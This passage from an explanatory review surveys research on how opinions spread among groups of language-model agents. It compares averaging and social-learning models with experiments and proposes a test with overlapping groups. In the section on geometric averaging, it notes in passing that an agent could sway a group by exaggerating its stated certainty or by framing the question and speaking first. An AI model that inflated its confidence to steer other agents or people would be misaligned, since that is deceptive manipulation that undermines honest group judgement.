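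Confident agents may therefore appear to dominate when their opinions just happen to match the model's bias. Probine and colleagues caution that their bias term could also include effects of the prompts and of how they measured opinions. An agent's position in the network can still matter in other tasks, since well-connected committed agents had a large advantage in naming games.

### Why fitted models look better than forecasts

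*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much better agreement with averaging models. Five agents discussed "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. The DeGroot model reproduced the opinions of DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly, with a total squared error of 0.0087. The fit was worst for Mistral Large, with an error of 1.10.

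Noah is fictional, so the language models were less likely to favour a particular answer than they are with vaccines or Bitcoin. In the study by He and colleagues, the weights were also estimated from the same discussion they were meant to explain. For five agents, the DeGroot model has 20 adjustable weights and the Friedkin–Johnsen model has 25 adjustable parameters, while 20 rounds provide only 95 steps from one opinion to the next. Yazici and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, which is a much harder test.

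Fitting an averaging model to a discussion can also make a bias look like influence. Suppose five agents start at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the language model's default draws all of them to 0.75. The averaging model can reproduce this by giving nearly all the influence to the agent that started at 0.75. If a different agent starts there in the next discussion, the fitted weights give the wrong forecast. The influence shares that Bause and colleagues fitted to debates could contain some of this error.

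When Probine and colleagues modelled discussions of climate change among Llama agents, the extra parameters from giving every link its own weight slightly improved the fit to the original discussions but raised the error in new ones from 0.249 to 0.310.

Even a good fit doesn't prove that agents influenced one another. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds and fill in a six-item questionnaire after each round. In a control condition, the agents answered the same questionnaire 20 times without discussion. The table shows the final spread of opinions, measured as the standard deviation on a scale from −1 to 1. The initial spread was 0.47.

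| Model | Without discussion | With discussion | Best fit to the discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | Drift towards the extremes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | Friedkin–Johnsen |

The Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted Claude Opus 5 best in all five runs, yet these agents converged just as much without hearing from other agents. Claude Sonnet 5 agents kept more of their disagreement when they discussed the issue than when they did not. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best-fitting model in most runs was one in which agents drift towards one common position, much like the bias that Probine and colleagues describe. The best-fitting model sometimes changed with the issue or the size of the population, so it is hardly a fixed property of each language model.

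### Some opinions spread more easily than others

Most classical models treat opposing opinions symmetrically, so swapping "launch" and "postpone" would reverse the result. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, tested this with the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. One hundred agents rated how much they agreed that it does on a seven-point scale. In each exchange, an agent heard another agent's argument and then moved one step towards it, moved one step away or stayed put.

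Populations of Llama 3.1 agents that started evenly divided between strong agreement and strong disagreement moved to agreement within about 20 to 40 rounds, unless the two sides had almost no contact. Cau and colleagues call this "agreement drift". In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), Cau, Pansanella and colleagues had already found that agents more readily accept opinions that agree with a discussion's framing.

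Because of the drift, minorities that agree with the statement do better than minorities that disagree. When 30% of the agents disagreed, their view vanished within 20 to 30 rounds in mixed networks. When 30% agreed, they lost ground too, but the majority never reached full consensus. In another version, where the prompt also listed the opinions of each agent's contacts, an agreeing minority of 30% pulled the majority towards moderate agreement, but a minority of 10% still lost.

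These results come from one run per configuration. The first version of the study reported a strong drift for Gemma. A later version, which repeated the runs, reported that Gemma 3 agents were largely static unless they knew their contacts' opinions. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain and depends on the model.

On the launch team, A might do better if the question were "Should we postpone?" than if it were "Should we launch?", because language model agents can be biased towards agreeing with the prompt. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) separates this bias from two others, one towards the model's own stance on the topic and one towards the stance of whichever agent starts the conversation. If all three apply, A could gain influence by wording the question and speaking first, without being any more confident.

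### How a majority of 16 can lose to two

An opinion can also make its holders harder to persuade. Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, had 18 agents decide how much funding to give a project. In each of 90 rounds, two random agents read each other's opinions and wrote new ones. The table shows the agents' average final split when 16 started in favour of full funding, one in favour of partial funding and one in favour of none. Agents who declined to name an amount count as giving none.

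| Project | Llama 3: full / partial / none | Mistral: full / partial / none |
|---|---|---|
| "Thing A" (neutral) | 7% / 93% / 0% | 1% / 4% / 96% |
| Affordable housing | 14% / 85% / 1% | 29% / 32% / 39% |
| Destructive bombs | 2% / 15% / 83% | 4% / 11% / 85% |

A majority of 89% collapsed in every case, although the two dissenters had not been made confident or committed. Llama agents looked for a midpoint between their own proposal and their partner's. Mistral agents often named no amount, and agents that had proposed nothing, or left the amount open, tended to keep that position. Cisneros-Velarde calls this a caution bias. In the naming game, only particular agents are committed, but here any agent that adopts such a position also becomes harder to win back.

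A safety bias probably explains most of the opposition to funding bombs. But when agents had to choose from three fixed options instead of writing freely, they usually agreed on partial funding, even for bombs. Memory helped the majority somewhat. When Llama agents could see their past opinions, 28% still favoured full funding for the neutral project at the end, compared with 7% without memory.

### Messages that aren't independent

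If several agents reach the same view separately, their agreement is stronger evidence than one agent's opinion. But agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and then they read one another's arguments. If the errors of any two of n agents have a correlation of r, averaging their judgements is only as accurate as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 25 agents are worth about two.

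Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how much diversity 25 agents lose by talking to one another and how much they lose without talking. The agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration and elections for ten rounds on three kinds of network. In a matching solo run, each agent reread only its own earlier answers. All the agents in a run used the same small open model.

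Solo agents lost 44% of the variance in their opinions. Agents in groups lost an average of 86% when they all read each other, 82% in a network of two clusters, and 70% in a network of mostly local links with a few shortcuts. In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended up with less diverse opinions than the same agents did alone.

The agents also rarely compromised. Each run started with 12 agents on each side and one neutral, but in 53 runs every agent that still had a stance ended on the same side. In 21 of these, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. An averaging model would put such a balanced group near neutral unless agents at one extreme had nearly all the influence.

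The two-cluster network most resembles the launch meetings, though pairwise links rather than shared members connected its clusters. The clusters ended with clearly different opinions in only one of 36 runs. But each cluster started with people on both sides, so there was no local majority that the separation could protect.

The argument for domination assumes that agents count repeated messages as new evidence. Fadel and colleagues came close to testing this with a strategy that merged near-identical arguments, hid who had made them, and told agents that the number of arguments was not a reason to change their minds. It cut the number of one-sided endings from 53 to five and doubled the final variance. But it also brought back arguments from the side that was disappearing and confronted settled agents with a devil's advocate, and these additions could explain the improvement just as well.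 Even the full strategy usually delayed the loss of half the variance by only about a round.

### Agents aren't interchangeable

Classical models usually give agents the same rule and vary a few numbers between them. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making agents different. Some agents received a social role, such as "mathematician", which their contacts could also see. Others ran on one of 14 specialist versions of Llama 3, trained further on subjects such as medicine or computer security. Networks of 48 agents judged whether 20 statements about medical treatments were correct.

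Assigned roles changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but hardly affected how much the population agreed. Adding specialists changed agreement much more. Contacts also consistently followed some agents more than others. In an earlier version with half as many runs, Savcisens and colleagues reported a shift in consensus more than twice as large.

This doesn't contradict the finding by Bause and colleagues that roles affect how much weight agents get in a debate. Savcisens and colleagues assigned roles at random across a large network, where the roles' effects could cancel out. The specialists' effect may also be larger simply because agents that share a model start with less disagreement for discussion to change.

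One classical simplification, a model that used only an agent's current belief and the share of the population holding each belief, closely reproduced the level of consensus in every scenario. In populations with specialists, knowing an agent's identity also helped predict what that agent would believe.

Language models also differ in whether their agents stay committed. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave ten agents firm personas on opposite sides. With each of the five models tested, all the agents kept to their side for 20 rounds when alone. In discussion, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed in two separate camps, the camps on GPT-5.6 Sol moved closer together, and 40% of the agents on Claude Opus 5 changed sides. The critical masses measured in naming games depend on agents that follow a script, so they may not apply to agents that are only prompted to be firm.

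The weights agents give one another can change too. When agents could choose whom to listen to, GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose those who already agreed with them, which preserved more disagreement. GPT-5.6 Sol agents showed no such preference. Probine and colleagues found that extra weight for like-minded contacts explained almost nothing, but in their experiment a program randomly picked which messages an agent read.

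### Where a classical model succeeds

Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, report one of the clearest successes. In non-Bayesian social learning, agents try to find out which of several possibilities is true. Each round has two steps:

1. Each agent gets a new private clue and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
2. It combines its belief with its neighbours' by taking a weighted geometric average and rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

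Networks of 12 and 23 agents had to identify a film from tags such as "crime" or "romance". The researchers separately asked the model how strongly each tag pointed to each film, then used the answers to predict how the agents' beliefs would change if all neighbours had equal weight. The agents' actual beliefs stayed close to this prediction for 15 rounds and settled on the right film. The researchers didn't adjust the prediction to match the discussions, so the match is stronger evidence than if they had.

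The geometric average also gives stated confidence a direct effect. With two possibilities, it means averaging the logarithms of the odds. If two agents count equally, one at 99% moves an undecided partner to 91%, while an ordinary average would give 75%. An agent can therefore sway a group by slightly exaggerating its certainty. Suppose A favours postponing, while six others each give that option a 30% chance. If A truthfully reports being 99% sure, the group's combined belief in postponing is 48%, but if A claims 99.9%, it is 56%. An ordinary average would be about 40% in both cases.

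This advantage should fade if clues keep coming, because the clues add up from round to round while A's initial certainty counts only once. The launch team would lack this protection against A, since it gets no new facts between meetings. In theory, all agents eventually find the truth if none of them completely rules it out at the start and their clues can jointly identify it. The experiment didn't test an overconfident agent, since all agents started with equal probabilities. Its agents also exchanged numbers instead of arguments, and the prompts led them through the same two steps as the model.

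### What a shared member passes on

Some agent systems already use overlapping groups. *HyperAgent* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) represents a team as a hypergraph in which each hyperedge joins the agents working on the same subtask. In a coding team, for example, a programmer might be in one group with a manager and in another with a code reviewer. A neural network adapts the groups to each task and learns from how well the team performs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the system answered 95% correctly and reduced the amount of text exchanged by 25%. These results cover only accuracy and the amount of text exchanged, so they don't show whether a confident mistake in one group would spread to the other.

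That may depend on what the shared member passes on. The experiments above used very different kinds of messages:

| What an agent receives from others | Where | What it reveals about their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full replies | Yazici and colleagues | Whatever the wording conveys |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | Fadel and colleagues | The wording, but not the confidence score each agent wrote down |
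| How many contacts agree, disagree or are unsure, and their roles | Savcisens and colleagues | Almost nothing, since 51% and 99% can count the same |
| Probabilities | Firsova and colleagues | The exact level |
| A name or letter | Naming games | Nothing |

If D gives the second launch meeting a tally such as "one for postponing, three for launching", E, F and G learn only that A was alone in wanting to postpone. If D passes on the full transcript, they can read A's own words, almost as if A were at the meeting. The message format can therefore matter as much as the number of shared members.

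### An experiment with overlapping groups

None of these experiments tracked a confident minority's view across groups of language model agents that share members. A direct test could use two groups of five that meet in turn and share one, two or three members. Agent A would attend only the first group and always give the same argument, with a stated confidence of 60%, 80% or 95%. The shared members would pass on the full discussion, a summary or only their answer. That makes 27 conditions, or 54 if A is tested arguing for each side. With about 100 discussions per condition, the experiment would usually detect a rise in A's success rate from 40% to 60%.

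Three controls would help to explain the results:

- Agents reconsider alone for the same number of rounds, which shows how far they drift without any discussion.
- Agents hear the same people one at a time, which shows whether facing a whole group matters.
- Scripted shared members never give up A's view, which separates their own wavering from the second group's resistance.

The theories make different predictions. If groups vote, success should jump between two and three shared members. If agents average opinions, the second group should move gradually. If they behave as in the naming game, one shared member may be enough. And if the model's default dominates, the side A argues for will matter more than A's confidence or the number of shared members.

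Until someone runs such a test, the evidence for each assumption comes from single groups and networks of pairs:

| Assumption | Evidence for | Evidence against | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents average one another's opinions | Disagreement shrinks at the predicted speed (Yazici and colleagues); good fits on a fictional topic (He and colleagues) | Forecasts of the final opinion were no better than chance (Yazici and colleagues) | More plausible when the model has no default on the topic |
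| Agents stay anchored to their own first opinion | Friedkin–Johnsen fits best for three of six models (Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues) | Anchors hardly improve predictions of new discussions (Probine and colleagues) | Varies by model; needs a control without discussion |
| Opposing opinions spread equally easily | Claude 3.5 Sonnet found both letters equally hard to overturn in a naming game | Agreement drift (Cau and colleagues); caution about funding (Cisneros-Velarde) | Options that the model and the wording don't favour |
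| Messages are independent | None of these experiments supports it | Agents lose diversity alone and lose more in groups (Fadel and colleagues) | Closest to true before discussion and with different models |
| Agents are interchangeable | Assigned roles barely change consensus (Savcisens and colleagues) | Specialists change it considerably (Savcisens and colleagues) | Populations that run on one model |
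| Committed agents stay committed | Firm personas hold when alone, and in discussion with GPT-4.1 (Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues) | 40% of Claude Opus 5 agents changed sides in discussion (Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues) | Guaranteed only when a script controls the agent |
| Agents combine evidence and others' beliefs as in social learning | Beliefs followed a forecast made without fitting (Firsova and colleagues) | No test with overconfident agents | A true answer, new clues every round and exchange of probabilities |
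| Shared members pass a view on unchanged | No direct test | Agents between clusters matched their partners least often in a naming game | Depends on what they pass on and whether they are committed |
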